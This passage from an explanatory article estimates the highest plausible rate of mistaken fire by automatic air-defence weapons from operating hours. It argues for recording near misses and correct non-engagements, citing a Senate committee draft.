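Highest plausible rate of mistaken fire ≈ 3 / hours in automatic mode near harmless aircraft

With 2,000 such hours, the true rate could still be as high as one mistake in about 670 hours, or one every 28 days of continuous operation. With 200,000 hours, the upper limit would be one mistake in about seven and a half years. Both calculations assume that future traffic resembles past traffic. No public source gives the actual number of hours, so a clean record could be strong evidence of reliability or almost none.

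Recording near misses would also help, because when a supervisor stops a gun in time, no accident occurs to reveal its error. The Senate committee's draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. The record would be most useful if it also counted the harmless aircraft that the weapons correctly ignored.
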